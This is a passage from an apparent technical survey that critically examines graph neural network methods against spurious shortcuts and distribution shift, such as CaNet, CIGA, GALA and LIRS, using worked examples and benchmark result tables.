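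This loss does not require the pseudo-environments to match real ones, and Wu, Nie and colleagues say that they need not. This leaves a gap in the argument, because with unlimited data a flexible network could minimise the loss by giving every node equal probabilities across the pseudo-environments and making every branch predict the probability of each label given the ego-graph in the training data. ERM aims for the same predictions. So if CaNet avoids a shortcut, the reason must be the network's structure or the course of training, not the optimum of its objective, which agrees with the impossibility result.

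Backdoor adjustment would not stop the model from relying on the citation index, even if the true environments were known. The label causes the index, so the index helps prediction within each environment. In the earlier example, the best weight on the index is 1/2 in the steady environment and 1/6 in the erratic one. Averaging the two predictions equally gives the index a weight of 1/3, which is more than the 1/4 it gets under ERM.

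CaNet nevertheless did well in its own paper's experiments. Each cell gives ERM's OOD result, then CaNet's. The figures are accuracy except for Twitch, where they are ROC-AUC.

| Dataset | With GCN | With GAT |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, planted spurious features | 74.3% → 96.1% | 91.1% → 97.3% |
| Pubmed, planted spurious features | 81.4% → 88.8% | 84.8% → 89.9% |
| Arxiv, 2014–2016 | 56.3% → 59.0% | 57.2% → 60.4% |
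| Arxiv, 2018–2020 | 45.8% → 56.3% | 46.2% → 59.6% |
| Twitch, ES network | 66.1% → 67.5% | 65.7% → 68.1% |

As in the removal test, the planted features in Cora and Pubmed are caused by the label. CaNet's causal account does not cover such features, so the large gains on these datasets cannot be evidence for that account. The choice of network also matters, since replacing GCN with GAT on Cora raised ERM's accuracy by 17 points without any OOD method. CaNet's layers also have several branches and separate weights for a node's own features, which may account for part of its advantage. On Arxiv, accuracy fell when the experimenters replaced the estimator with a plain average of the branches, so the learned mixture does contribute to accuracy.

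CaNet needs much less computation than EERM because its computation is proportional to the number of layers, branches and existing edges. Arxiv has about 1.2 million edges, so two layers with three branches process about 7 million edge messages per pass. One EERM generator would need to compute 28.7 billion scores for the same graph. CaNet ran on all six datasets in its paper with a 16 GB GPU.

*Expand Horizon* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) extends this approach by first inferring an environment from the whole graph, then using it to guide inference in each layer. This is sensible given the impossibility result, because the whole graph can reveal regional differences that no single ego-graph contains.

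### IENE and partitions that come from the input

IENE combines inferred environments with edited graphs. It splits what it learns about an ego-graph $G_v$ into an invariant part $h_i$ and an environmental part $h_e$ by minimising

$$-I(h_i; Y) - I(G_v; h_e, h_i) + I(h_e; h_i).$$

The first term makes $h_i$ informative about the label, the second makes the two parts together describe the ego-graph, and the third keeps the two parts independent of each other. IENE then computes a partition from $h_e$ and applies Lin and colleagues' min-max penalty, replacing the extra variable $Z$ with $h_e$.

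This loss does not separate invariant features from spurious ones. The citation index predicts the label, so putting it in $h_i$ lowers the first term. It also correlates with venue, so leaving it in $h_e$ raises the third. Both terms are therefore lower when the model treats the index as invariant.

If the index does end up in $h_e$, the partition can make the invariant feature look highly unstable. In the yes-or-no example, venue is invariant and is right 75% of the time in both real environments. If the papers are split by their citation index, a venue that points to sub-area A is right 94% of the time among papers whose index also points to A, but only 35% of the time among the other papers.

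A model that keeps both features incurs no penalty under this split, or under any other split that depends only on those features. The features already determine which group a paper belongs to, so a separate classifier for each group cannot do better than a shared one. In general, a split computed from the ego-graph cannot penalise a model that keeps the whole ego-graph, if its classifier is flexible enough. A split by publication year can penalise such a model if the year is not among the features, because the year can then add information.

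Yang and colleagues prove that IENE's objective identifies the invariant features by extending a theorem of Lin and colleagues to graphs. But the proof assumes that the partition is informative enough to expose every spurious feature, and a partition of the input cannot meet this condition for such a model. The penalty may still be useful in practice for a restricted classifier. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that IENE may discard some invariant features when the environment affects them directly.

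The second half of IENE edits the graph. For each inferred environment, it searches for altered features and edges that the environment estimator assigns to that environment with near certainty. The edits therefore have a direction, whereas EERM's generators accept any change that increases the variance. IENE then penalises differences in each node's loss across the $K$ altered graphs:

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{v}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{k}\ \big(\ell_{v,k} - \bar\ell_v\big)^2,$$

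where $\ell_{v,k}$ is the loss on node $v$ in graph $k$ and $\bar\ell_v$ is that node's average over the graphs.

This penalty detects differences in a node's loss between graphs that V-REx misses when they cancel out in the average. Suppose one node has losses of 0 and 1 in two graphs and another has losses of 1 and 0. The average risk is 0.5 in both graphs, so the V-REx variance penalty is zero, but the node-by-node penalty is 0.25. The node-by-node penalty can be calculated only because the altered graphs contain the same nodes. Two real environments, such as papers from different years, usually have no matching nodes to compare.

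Yang and colleagues report that IENE outperformed existing methods on two synthetic and four real datasets. Its two parts rely on different assumptions, so we can't conclude from a good overall result that the inferred partition matches real environments.

### SCL-GNN and suspicious dependence

SCL-GNN, the 2026 method of Zhang and Dai, uses no environments at all. It looks for representations that are statistically related to the model's class scores but have little influence on them. The measure of dependence is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect non-linear relations. With Gaussian kernels, it is zero only if two variables are independent. The measure of influence is the gradient of the scores with respect to the representation $Z_v$, as in the explanation method Grad-CAM. The loss adds up the excess of one over the other:

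$$\sum_v \max\!\big(0,\ \mathrm{HSIC}(y_v, Z_v) - \text{average gradient of the scores at } Z_v\big).$$

A learner module uses this loss to fine-tune the GNN on labelled and unlabelled nodes, excluding the test nodes. The method assumes that high dependence with low influence is a sign of a spurious feature.

The linear citation example can test that assumption. With a linear kernel and rescaling, HSIC becomes the squared correlation between a feature and the prediction, and the gradient is the feature's weight. The table shows this measure for each feature separately, using $\overline{a^2} = 9$ and venue averages with mean zero. In the first two cases, $s^2 = 1$. In the third, the training data are so steady that the index nearly copies the label, with added noise of total variance 0.1, and ERM relies almost entirely on the index.

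| Model and feature | Dependence | Weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, venue | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| ERM, citation index | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Invariant rule, venue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Invariant rule, citation index | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| ERM with near-copy index, venue | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| ERM with near-copy index, citation index | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

In the first case, the measure correctly rates the index as more likely to be spurious than venue. But the index scores even higher under the invariant rule, which does not use it, because the index still correlates with venue and therefore with the prediction. In the last case, the measure wrongly identifies venue as the spurious feature, because the model relies heavily on the shortcut and the measure counts the shortcut as influential.

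The difference therefore identifies features that correlate with the prediction without driving it, whereas a harmful shortcut does drive the prediction. It does not identify features that are spurious in the sense that their relation to the label changes between environments. The measure also depends on units. Dividing every citation index by 10 would multiply its weight by 10 without changing the correlation, and in the first case the difference would become negative.

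Zhang and Dai offer some direct evidence that the method reduces reliance on spurious features. In a fine-tuned GCN, the median weight on the spurious node features was lower than on the clean ones. A comparison with the same network before fine-tuning would be more informative, since the weights on the two groups of features could have differed from the start.

HSIC's memory use also grows with the square of the sample size, because it compares every pair of nodes in a sample. A sample of 1,000 nodes needs two tables of a million entries each, which take little memory, but using all the nodes of Arxiv at once would run into the same memory problem as EERM. Zhang and Dai estimate HSIC from samples, and report results for SCL-GNN on Products.

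### Class structure in place of environments

Two methods from the previous section also train without environment labels. CIA-LRA, from Wang and colleagues, relies on nearby nodes and their neighbours' labels. CGRL, from Lu and colleagues, assumes that the stable part of a representation is what nodes of the same class share. Lu and colleagues report that CGRL, the more recent method, outperformed strong baselines under several kinds of shift.

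Lu and colleagues argue that forcing a representation to be the same across environments can remove useful local structure along with the noise. They also describe a symptom they call Info-Jitter, in which the mutual information between a model's representations and the true labels fluctuates during training. On Cora, this mutual information settled smoothly for both a GCN and CaNet when there was no distribution shift. It fluctuated throughout training when the team trained on nodes with many links and used nodes with few links as OOD data.

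They attribute the fluctuation to spurious correlations and report that CGRL reduces it. But it could also have other causes, such as differences in the number of links. Nodes with few links average over fewer neighbours, so their representations are noisier even if every feature is invariant. Repeating the measurement on a graph with planted spurious features and no difference in the number of links would distinguish the two explanations.

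CGRL's assumption can also fail, as in the earlier example where alignment penalised venue more heavily than the citation index. Recognising such a case requires environment labels or some other information from outside the training graph.

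## When the label belongs to a whole graph

When a GNN predicts one label for a whole graph, a shortcut can be a node feature, such as colour in a graph made from a picture of a digit, or a part of the graph that merely accompanies the label. In a molecule, for example, a small functional group may determine a chemical property, while the scaffold, the frame that holds the molecule together, only tends to occur with that property in the training data. The literature calls the part that determines the label the invariant subgraph, $G_c$, and the rest the spurious subgraph, $G_s$.

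Many methods for whole graphs try to find $G_c$ and classify the graph from it alone. This can remove a spurious scaffold, but it often can't remove a spurious colour. For example, if each node is a patch of a picture of a coloured digit, any subgraph that contains the digit also contains its colour.

### When the spurious part adds information

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, distinguish two cases by how the spurious part of the graph arises. $C$ denotes the factors behind $G_c$, $S$ those behind $G_s$, $Y$ the label and $E$ the environment. In both cases $C$ determines $Y$, apart from noise.

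- With fully informative invariant features (FIIF), $S$ depends on $C$ and $E$. Once $C$ is known, $S$ reveals nothing more about the label.
- With partially informative invariant features (PIIF), $S$ depends on $Y$ and $E$. It can then reveal something about the label that $C$ does not, because it also reflects the label's noise.

The numbers from Colored MNIST show the difference. Shape gives the right label 75% of the time, and colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images. Suppose shape points to class A and colour to class B. Colour depends on the label here (PIIF), so the probability of class A falls from 75% to

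$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.15}{0.75 \times 0.15 + 0.25 \times 0.85} \approx 35\%.$$

If the colour depended on the shape instead (FIIF), the probability would stay at 75%.

*Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta, 2025) illustrates PIIF with $Y = C + N_c$ and $S = Y + N_s$, where $N_c$ and $N_s$ are noise. This is the linear citation example again, with the citation index as $S$. If $N_c$ varies much more than $N_s$, the spurious part $S$ predicts $Y$ better than $C$ does.

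The two cases correspond to the two causes of shortcut learning described earlier: extra information for PIIF and ease of learning for FIIF.

### How CIGA selects a subgraph

Chen and colleagues use graphs that contain either a house-shaped motif or a cycle to show how existing methods fail. In the training data, houses mostly occur with a hexagon and with green nodes. ERM fails because the hexagon and the colour both predict the label well.

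They give several reasons why IRM also fails. Test graphs may lie outside the range of the training graphs, where a non-linear model's invariance in training doesn't guarantee invariance. One graph can also contain shortcuts of both kinds. IRM also needs environment labels, which are expensive to obtain for graphs, and randomly assigned groups can't replace them. In the two-environment citation example, a random split would give both groups the same mixture of steady and erratic papers. ERM's weight of 1/4 on the index would then be optimal in each group, so the IRM penalty would be zero.

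Chen and colleagues nevertheless used random groups for IRM and V-REx in their experiments, so their scores for these methods are weak evidence of how well the penalties could work with real environment labels.

Their own method, CIGA, splits the GNN into two networks. One selects a subgraph $\hat G_c$, and the other predicts the label from it. The selected subgraph should predict the label and also have as much as possible in common with the subgraphs selected from other graphs of the same class. In practice, training adds the loss

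$$-\log \frac{e^{\phi(h,\,h^+)}}{e^{\phi(h,\,h^+)} + \sum_i e^{\phi(h,\,h_i^-)}},$$

where $h$ represents the selected subgraph, $h^+$ one from a graph with the same label, $h_i^-$ those from graphs with other labels, and $\phi$ measures similarity. With three graphs from other classes, the loss is 1.39 if all the similarities are equal. It falls to 0.34 if the similarity is 2 for the same-class pair and 0 for the others.

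This is class-conditional alignment without environment labels, applied to part of the graph. It needs a limit on the size of the subgraph, since otherwise the selector could keep everything. A second version, CIGAv2, replaces the limit with a reward for leaving information about the label in the remainder, $\hat G_s$, on the condition that

$$I(\hat G_s; Y) \le I(\hat G_c; Y).$$

Chen and colleagues prove that both versions find an invariant model under assumptions that include $H(C \mid Y) \le H(S \mid Y)$, meaning that the invariant part varies no more within a class than the spurious part does. This assumption excludes the earlier case in which alignment penalised venue more heavily than the citation index. Pooled data alone cannot identify the invariant features, so both versions need the assumption in place of environment labels.

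Colored MNIST violates CIGAv2's condition. If shape and colour are treated as two-valued features, shape has 0.81 bits of uncertainty within a class and colour has 0.61. Colour also carries more information about the label, 0.39 bits against 0.19, so the condition rules out the correct split. Halder and colleagues make this objection to the condition for PIIF in general.

Chen and colleagues tested CIGA on SPMotif, a set of artificial graphs that each join a motif to a base. The bias is how strongly the motif and base are correlated in the training data. In a second version, node features also correlate with the label. The table gives test accuracy.

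| Method | Base only, bias 0.33 | Base only, bias 0.90 | Base and features, bias 0.33 | Base and features, bias 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.5% | 49.6% | 58.2% | 41.4% |
| IRM, random groups | 57.2% | 45.7% | 58.2% | 40.7% |
| V-REx, random groups | 54.6% | 48.9% | 57.8% | 43.3% |
| CIGAv2 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 72.4% | 54.3% |

CIGAv2 is clearly the most accurate of these methods. But at a bias of 0.90, adding the feature shortcut lowers CIGAv2's accuracy by nine points and ERM's by eight, so CIGA's advantage seems to come from handling the base better. The shortcut is only part of the difficulty. With three motifs, a bias of 0.33 amounts to no bias, yet ERM scores 29 points below the 88.7% it reaches on shuffled data. The test graphs also differ in size from the training graphs, which probably explains much of that gap.

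### GALA and the pairs that expose a shortcut

Some methods create new environments by recombining graphs. GREA, for instance, joins the estimated invariant part of one graph to the estimated spurious part of another. If the model has mistaken the base for the invariant part, the new graphs keep each label with its base and swap the motifs, which makes the shortcut look even more reliable.

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) sets out two conditions under which learning without environment labels can work. First, the training data must contain groups of graphs between which the spurious part's relationship to the label changes but the invariant part's does not. Second, the same part must be the stronger predictor in every training environment, so that a method can identify which part an ordinary model will rely on.

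The paper's own method is GALA. As Halder and colleagues describe it, GALA first trains an assistant model, usually with ERM, that tends to use the spurious part of the graph. It then splits the graphs by whether the assistant classifies them correctly, and aligns the selected subgraphs of same-class graphs across the two groups.

Suppose 90 of the 100 graphs in a class have the usual base, and the assistant model predicts the class from the base alone. It gets those 90 right and the other 10 wrong, so every pair that GALA aligns has different bases. If CIGA drew its pairs at random from the class, both graphs would have the usual base about 81% of the time, and alignment would do little to discourage use of the base. But if the assistant model predicted from the motif, GALA would pair graphs with different motifs and discourage use of the motif, which is the invariant part.

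Halder and colleagues compared these methods on artificial graphs with a known strength for each part. GIL infers environments from the estimated spurious parts. Their own method, RIG, uses GALA's alignment and adds a reward for information that both parts share about the label.

| Method | Invariant 0.8, spurious 0.6 | Invariant 0.8, spurious 0.9 | Invariant 0.7, spurious 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
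| ERM | 77.4% | 50.8% | 42.1% |
| GIL | 83.6% | 51.6% | 39.9% |
| CIGAv2 | 74.4% | 49.2% | 38.6% |
| GALA | 83.3% | 76.5% | 64.4% |
| RIG | 83.0% | 77.8% | 65.6% |

GIL does well when the invariant part is the stronger predictor but loses 32 points when the spurious part becomes stronger, while GALA loses only seven. CIGAv2 does no better than ERM in any of the three settings, which is very different from its result on SPMotif.

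### LIRS: learning the spurious features first

In *Learning Graph Invariance by Harnessing Spuriosity*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that looking for invariant features directly can miss some of them. If a molecule has three functional groups that each indicate its label, a model that recognises only one can satisfy the IRM condition. Once that group predicts the training labels well, learning the other two would barely reduce the average loss. The model then fails on molecules that have only the groups it never learned.

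To test this, they built graphs with three invariant motifs each. They randomly removed two motifs from each test graph that a model had classified correctly, then measured how much the probability of the correct class changed. They summarized these changes with the Wasserstein distance, which is zero if no prediction changes. On two versions of the data, the distance was 0.36 and 0.32 for IRMv1, 0.32 and 0.31 for V-REx, and 0.15 and 0.16 for their own method, LIRS.

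The result supports their argument, but the comparison leaves out ERM, so it doesn't show that the penalties cause the problem. A model that had learned all three motifs might also become less confident after losing two of them, because it adds up evidence from all three.

A second experiment measured accuracy. Half of the training graphs had two invariant motifs, but every test graph had only one.

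| Method | Bias 0.40 | Bias 0.60 | Bias 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 72.8% | 63.8% |
| IRM | 76.0% | 70.9% | 66.6% |
| V-REx | 79.0% | 73.8% | 65.3% |
| LIRS | 82.2% | 75.3% | 71.3% |

LIRS scores highest at every bias level, but it beats V-REx by only 1.5 to 6 points. IRM and V-REx mostly score above ERM here, so learning an incomplete set of invariant features did not make them worse than ordinary training.

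LIRS first learns the spurious features, then uses them to correct what ERM would learn. The idea comes from EQuAD, the method in *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2024). EQuAD uses self-supervised training, which needs no labels, to make a summary of the whole graph share as much information as possible with the representation of each node. If a graph has 20 nodes in its base and five in its motif, the summary shares more information by describing the base. The paper shows theoretically that, under certain conditions, the summary contains only spurious features when $G_s$ is sufficiently larger than $G_c$. On two SPMotif datasets, a classifier fitted to these summaries scored below 40% on test graphs.

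LIRS strengthens this effect and then applies the result in three steps.

1. An explanation method, GSAT, marks the nodes in each graph that are probably invariant. If removing them lowers the predicted probability of the label by more than a set threshold, LIRS trains the summary to share less information with those nodes and more with the rest. Otherwise it treats all nodes alike.
2. LIRS clusters the summaries within each class, so that each cluster should correspond to one spurious pattern, such as one type of base. A linear classifier then gives each graph a probability $s$ of belonging to its cluster.
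3. A GNN trains on the usual prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times a loss for predicting the cluster probabilities. Each graph has the weight $(1 - s^\gamma)/\gamma$ in the second loss. With $\gamma = 1$, a graph with $s = 0.9$ has a weight of 0.1 and one with $s = 0.4$ has a weight of 0.6.

Clustering within classes matters when every base is equally common in every class. In that case, a classifier that predicted the label from the base would learn nothing and could not tell the bases apart, but clustering still can.

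The third step is harder to justify because a loss that rewards the GNN for predicting the spurious cluster would, on its own, train it to keep the spurious features. According to the theorem behind LIRS, some value of $\gamma$ and some number of clusters lead to a purely invariant representation, but the theorem does not give those values.

On GOOD-Motif, a benchmark of motifs attached to bases, LIRS scored 75.5% on new types of base, compared with 68.7% for ERM, and 75.0% on graphs of a different size, compared with 51.7%. The headline gain of 25.5% is the relative improvement over EQuAD on the size test, a difference of 15 percentage points.

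### Pruning edges and maximising the norm

PrunE, from Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, removes edges that look uninformative instead of trying to identify the invariant ones. It adds two penalties to the ordinary loss:

$$\lambda_1\left(\frac{\text{edges kept}}{\text{all edges}} - \eta\right)^2 + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{lowest } K\%} |p_{ij} - \epsilon| .$$

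The first penalty keeps the share of retained edges near a target $\eta$, typically between 0.5 and 0.85. The second pushes the lowest retention probabilities $p_{ij}$ towards a value $\epsilon$ close to zero. The prediction loss keeps these penalties from removing useful edges.

On GOOD-Motif, PrunE scored 91.5% on graphs with new types of base, far above LIRS, but only 66.5% on graphs of a different size, where LIRS scored higher. In a version where the base correlates with the label in training, PrunE scored 90.3% and ERM 81.4%.

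PrunE is weak against shortcuts because its prediction loss preserves any edge that helps to predict the label, including a spurious one. The paper acknowledges that strongly correlated spurious edges can survive, and under PIIF, keeping them is the best way to lower the training loss. PrunE is therefore better suited to removing distracting parts of a graph than to removing a strong shortcut. Deleting edges also does not change the colour of the remaining nodes.

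In *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (October 2025), Qiu, Zou and colleagues present a method that needs neither IRM nor environment labels. They assume that the invariant subgraph varies less between environments than the rest of the graph. They measure this variation by the norm, or size, of a GNN's representation, which they found to shrink as inputs became less like the training data. They attribute the shrinkage to the network's weights, which amplify only the few directions that matter for familiar inputs.

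Their method, IDG, keeps a fixed share of each graph's edges, usually half. It alternates between training a predictor on the selected subgraph and training the selector with the loss

$$\text{prediction loss} - \lambda_1 \log \lVert H_Z \rVert + \lambda_2 \times \text{compactness loss},$$

where $H_Z$ is the predictor's representation of the selected subgraph. Only the selector receives the norm term, so the predictor cannot satisfy it by enlarging its own weights.

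The weakness is that a common shortcut is familiar too. If 90% of the graphs in a class have the same base, that base should not make the norm small. The colours planted with a value of 100 in an earlier experiment would probably make it unusually large.

On coloured-digit graphs, IDG scored 55.3% and ERM 27.8%, but IDG without the norm term scored 49.6%. Most of the improvement over ERM therefore came from the rest of the method. Adding the norm term to an ordinary GNN did not help, with a score of 27.3%.

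### Corrections from a person

A person who knows the task can supply information that the training data lack. In August 2026, Younesian and colleagues proposed XIGL, in which an expert looks at explanations of a GNN's predictions and marks the nodes that should matter. Let $e_j$ be 1 for a relevant node and 0 for any other, and let $s_j$ measure how strongly the predictions respond to node $j$. XIGL adds the penalty

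$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_j (1 - e_j)\, s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2},$$

which is the share of the model's sensitivity that falls on irrelevant nodes. With one relevant and one irrelevant node, the fraction is 0.5 if the model responds equally to both and 0.1 if it responds three times as strongly to the relevant one. Dividing by the total prevents the model from lowering the penalty by becoming less sensitive to everything.

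The test of XIGL used digit graphs with coloured patches in two corners. The colours match the digit in training but are random in testing. The table gives test accuracy when every training graph had a correction.

| Network | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 26.3% | 30.6% |
| GIN | 0.2% | 33.4% |
| GraphSAGE | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| GAT | 22.6% | 25.3% |

Corrections greatly improved GIN's accuracy but made little difference to the other networks. GIN's original accuracy of 0.2% is well below the 10% or so expected from a rule based on random colours, which suggests that the test colours almost always pointed to a wrong digit.

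Correcting every graph takes a lot of an expert's time, so XIGL can also choose which graphs to show the expert. One strategy picks graphs whose explanations concentrate on a few nodes, on the theory that a model is often most confident when it uses a shortcut. With 500 corrections, this strategy gave 28.8% for GCN and 27.8% for GIN, but choosing graphs at random gave 32.7% for GIN.

The corrections in these experiments came from the known answers rather than from people, so the results don't show how well real experts would do. The corrections also apply to nodes, which works here because the colour is in the corners. If the digit itself were coloured, the expert would have to mark the coloured nodes as relevant, and the colour would remain.

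### What the coloured-digit scores measure

The most widely used coloured-digit graphs come from the benchmark by Gui and colleagues. The table shows results from *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (Shen, Miao and colleagues, 2025), which ran each method five times. Guessing would score about 10%. IGM trains on mixtures of invariant and spurious subgraphs from different graphs. MPHIL, the paper's own method, compares each graph with several typical representations of every class.

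| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 26.6% | 2.4 |
| IRM | 29.6% | 2.1 |
| V-REx | 27.1% | 2.9 |
| CIGA | 25.1% | 3.1 |
| IGM | 34.0% | 4.2 |
| EQuAD | 40.3% | 4.0 |
| GALA | 40.6% | 2.1 |
| MPHIL | 41.3% | 3.9 |

With five runs each, V-REx and CIGA are indistinguishable from ERM. IRM's three-point lead is about twice its standard error, which is only weak evidence of an improvement. IGM's seven-point lead is stronger evidence.

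Qiu and colleagues' newer results are higher, at 49.9% for LIRS and 55.3% for IDG, with standard deviations of 2.6 and 3.7. But they also report 49.0% for EQuAD, almost nine points above its score in the table, although the ERM scores are close. Differences this large between papers make it unsafe to rank methods that were not tested together.

These low scores may come from unfamiliar colours rather than shortcut learning. Shen and colleagues list 42,000 training graphs and 7,000 each for validation and testing, which matches the covariate-shift version of the benchmark. In that version, colour is unrelated to the digit in training, and the test digits have a colour absent from training. Using that version would also explain why IRM and V-REx add so little, since shape relates to the digit in the same way for every training colour, leaving little variation for the penalties to reduce.

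Graphs made from the original two-class Colored MNIST are a better test, because colour predicts the label in training but usually indicates the wrong one in testing. Chen et al. and Halder et al. both report results on such graphs. The table gives accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Chen and colleagues | Halder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.0% (5.5) | 20.8% (3.8) |
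| IRM, random groups | 31.6% (9.5) | – |
| V-REx, random groups | 10.3% (0.5) | – |
| CIGAv2 | 44.9% (4.3) | 22.6% (12.3) |
| GALA | – | 69.0% (0.5) |
| RIG | – | 69.0% (0.7) |

Guessing would score 50% here, and a rule based on colour alone would score 10%, almost exactly V-REx's result. CIGAv2 still scores below guessing in both papers. GALA and RIG come close to 75%, the most a rule based on shape can score. This is the clearest evidence that a method can suppress a feature shortcut on whole graphs without environment labels. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in these data, so an ERM assistant is likely to rely on it, as GALA requires.

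The motif experiments test only whether a method can ignore a spurious subgraph. Molecules are a more realistic test, but nobody knows exactly which parts of them are spurious. On three drug-discovery datasets, Chen and colleagues report that ERM had ROC-AUC scores of 71.8, 68.9 and 66.7, while CIGAv2 had 73.2, 69.7 and 67.8. ERM scored about 85 on all three when trained and tested on shuffled data, so CIGAv2 closed at most about a tenth of the gap between ERM's scores with and without shuffling.

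## Judging whether the training worked

A model's OOD score can rise even if the model relies on spurious features as much as before. On the university web pages of WebKB, for example, Wang and colleagues raised ERM's accuracy under covariate shift from 16.1% to 31.5% by replacing a GCN with a GAT, without any invariance objective. A model can also come to rely less on a shortcut without scoring higher, if the shortcut still works in the test environment. Showing that an objective suppresses a shortcut therefore requires a fair comparison of scores and separate evidence about which features the model uses.

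### The node tasks in GOOD

Most comparisons of node-level methods use GOOD, a benchmark by Gui and colleagues. It has five node-level datasets, two of which have two versions each.

| Dataset | Nodes and labels | What differs between environments |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | About 19,800 papers in 70 classes | Number of distinct words, or node degree |
| Arxiv | Computer-science papers in 40 subject areas | Year, or node degree |
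| Twitch | Streamers, by whether they stream mature content | Language |
| WebKB | University web pages in five classes | University |
| CBAS | Artificial graph, four structural roles | Node colour |

To create a covariate shift in real data, the benchmark sorts nodes by the chosen property and cuts the list into blocks, so that no block appears in both training and testing. For a concept shift, it assigns each node to an environment with a probability that depends on both the property and the label. For example, training environments might contain mostly high-degree papers from one group of classes, and test environments mostly high-degree papers from another.

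With 70 classes, specifying a probability for every combination is impractical, so Gui and colleagues divide the labels into just two groups. The resulting shortcut is weak because a paper's degree then helps predict its group but is of little use in predicting its class within the group. On the concept-shift version of Cora based on words, ERM scored 66.1% in the training distribution and 64.6% outside it, so there is little lost accuracy for an invariance method to recover.

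The benchmark's training environments also have similar correlations by design, because mixing different ones would weaken the shortcut. This keeps the training data clearly different from the test data, but it leaves little variation between training environments for IRM and V-REx to use.

Unsurprisingly, these methods barely differ from ERM in the benchmark's results. Averaged over the 14 node-level shifts, IRM gained 0.04 points over ERM, V-REx 0.13 and GroupDRO 0.32. V-REx's average matched ERM's to two decimal places on both versions of WebKB, so the selected penalty probably had almost no effect there.

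Mixup, the most successful method, trains on blends of pairs of nodes and their labels and is not designed to find invariant features. It had the best out-of-distribution (OOD) score on six of the 14 shifts. However, it ran on a modified GCN, so part of its advantage may come from the modified network.

### Small gains and noisy datasets

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a three-layer GAT on every dataset except Twitch. The table gives the average OOD accuracy over six covariate shifts and six concept shifts. The last two columns give the gain over ERM, in percentage points, on the Cora and Arxiv shifts alone.

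| Method | Covariate | Concept | Gain on Cora and Arxiv, covariate | Gain on Cora and Arxiv, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.7% | 59.6% | – | – |
| IRM | 57.6% | 59.5% | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| V-REx | 58.5% | 59.8% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| CIA | 59.7% | 60.9% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| CIA-LRA | 61.9% | 63.0% | 2.0 | 2.7 |

V-REx's average lead of 0.7 points over ERM under covariate shift comes almost entirely from two of the six datasets, WebKB and CBAS. On WebKB, ERM scored 31.5% with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, and V-REx scored 34.1% with a standard deviation of 8.3. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is about six points, more than twice the difference. That error adds one point of uncertainty to the average, so the 0.7-point lead is no evidence that V-REx helped.

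These standard deviations cover only the variation between training runs. The covariate version of WebKB has 126 OOD test pages and the concept version has 109, so one page changes the score by almost a point. A different sample of 126 pages from the same universities would typically change a score of 30% by about four points. Comparing two models page by page would cancel some of this variation, but that can't be done from the reported averages.

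The evidence for CIA-LRA is much stronger. On the concept-shift version of Cora based on degree, it scored 67.1%, compared with 61.4% for ERM, with standard deviations below 0.4 points. On the concept-shift version of CBAS, using a GCN, it scored 94.5%, compared with 82.1% for ERM. The CBAS result is more informative about shortcuts because the experimenters created the correlation between colour and label, so they know which feature is spurious.

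Some of CIA-LRA's gain probably has nothing to do with shortcuts. On the word-based concept-shift version of Cora, it scored 68.1% OOD with a GAT, while ERM scored 66.1% in distribution with a GCN. Dropping a shortcut should bring OOD accuracy closer to in-distribution accuracy, not above it. The comparison is loose because the nodes and networks differ, but CIA-LRA also has a learned edge mask that could improve predictions in any environment. In-distribution scores for the same GATs would help show how much of the gain comes from a better network and how much from relying less on spurious features.

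The evidence for CIA is weaker than its averages suggest. With the GAT under concept shift, Mixup scored 38.5% on WebKB, which was the main reason its average (61.6%) was higher than CIA's (60.9%). Under covariate shift, Mixup scored only 20.4% on WebKB, about the same as guessing.

### Conflicting results for EERM

EERM had higher OOD scores than ERM on most test graphs in the original experiments, but later tests on GOOD are far less favourable to EERM. Each cell gives ERM's accuracy, then EERM's.

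| Dataset and shift | Gui and colleagues, GCN | Wang and colleagues, GCN | Wang and colleagues, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora by degree, covariate | 56.3% → 56.9% | – | 55.3% → 46.6% |
| Cora by degree, concept | 60.5% → 58.4% | – | 61.4% → 48.1% |
| CBAS, covariate | 76.0% → 52.9% | 78.6% → 40.5% | 65.2% → 60.5% |
| WebKB, covariate | 14.3% → 24.6% | 16.1% → 16.2% | 31.5% → 33.3% |
| Arxiv, every version | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |

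The second column has gaps because EERM also ran out of memory on Cora when Wang and colleagues trained it with a GCN. They copied the missing scores from the benchmark, so their table compares the benchmark's EERM score of 56.9% with their own ERM score of 55.8%, a lead of 1.1 points. EERM's lead over the benchmark's ERM score is 0.6 points.

EERM's largest gain in the benchmark, ten points on WebKB, disappeared in the second set of GCN experiments. The gain may have come from a higher learning rate rather than the invariance objective. Gui and colleagues trained EERM with a learning rate of 0.005 on WebKB and Twitch and every other method with 0.001, and EERM's largest gains over ERM were on the covariate versions of those two datasets. On WebKB, EERM was also more accurate than ERM within the training distribution, at 47.0% compared with 38.3%. Gui and colleagues state that all models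 trained to convergence, but running ERM with the higher learning rate would be a simple way to check whether it explains the gains.

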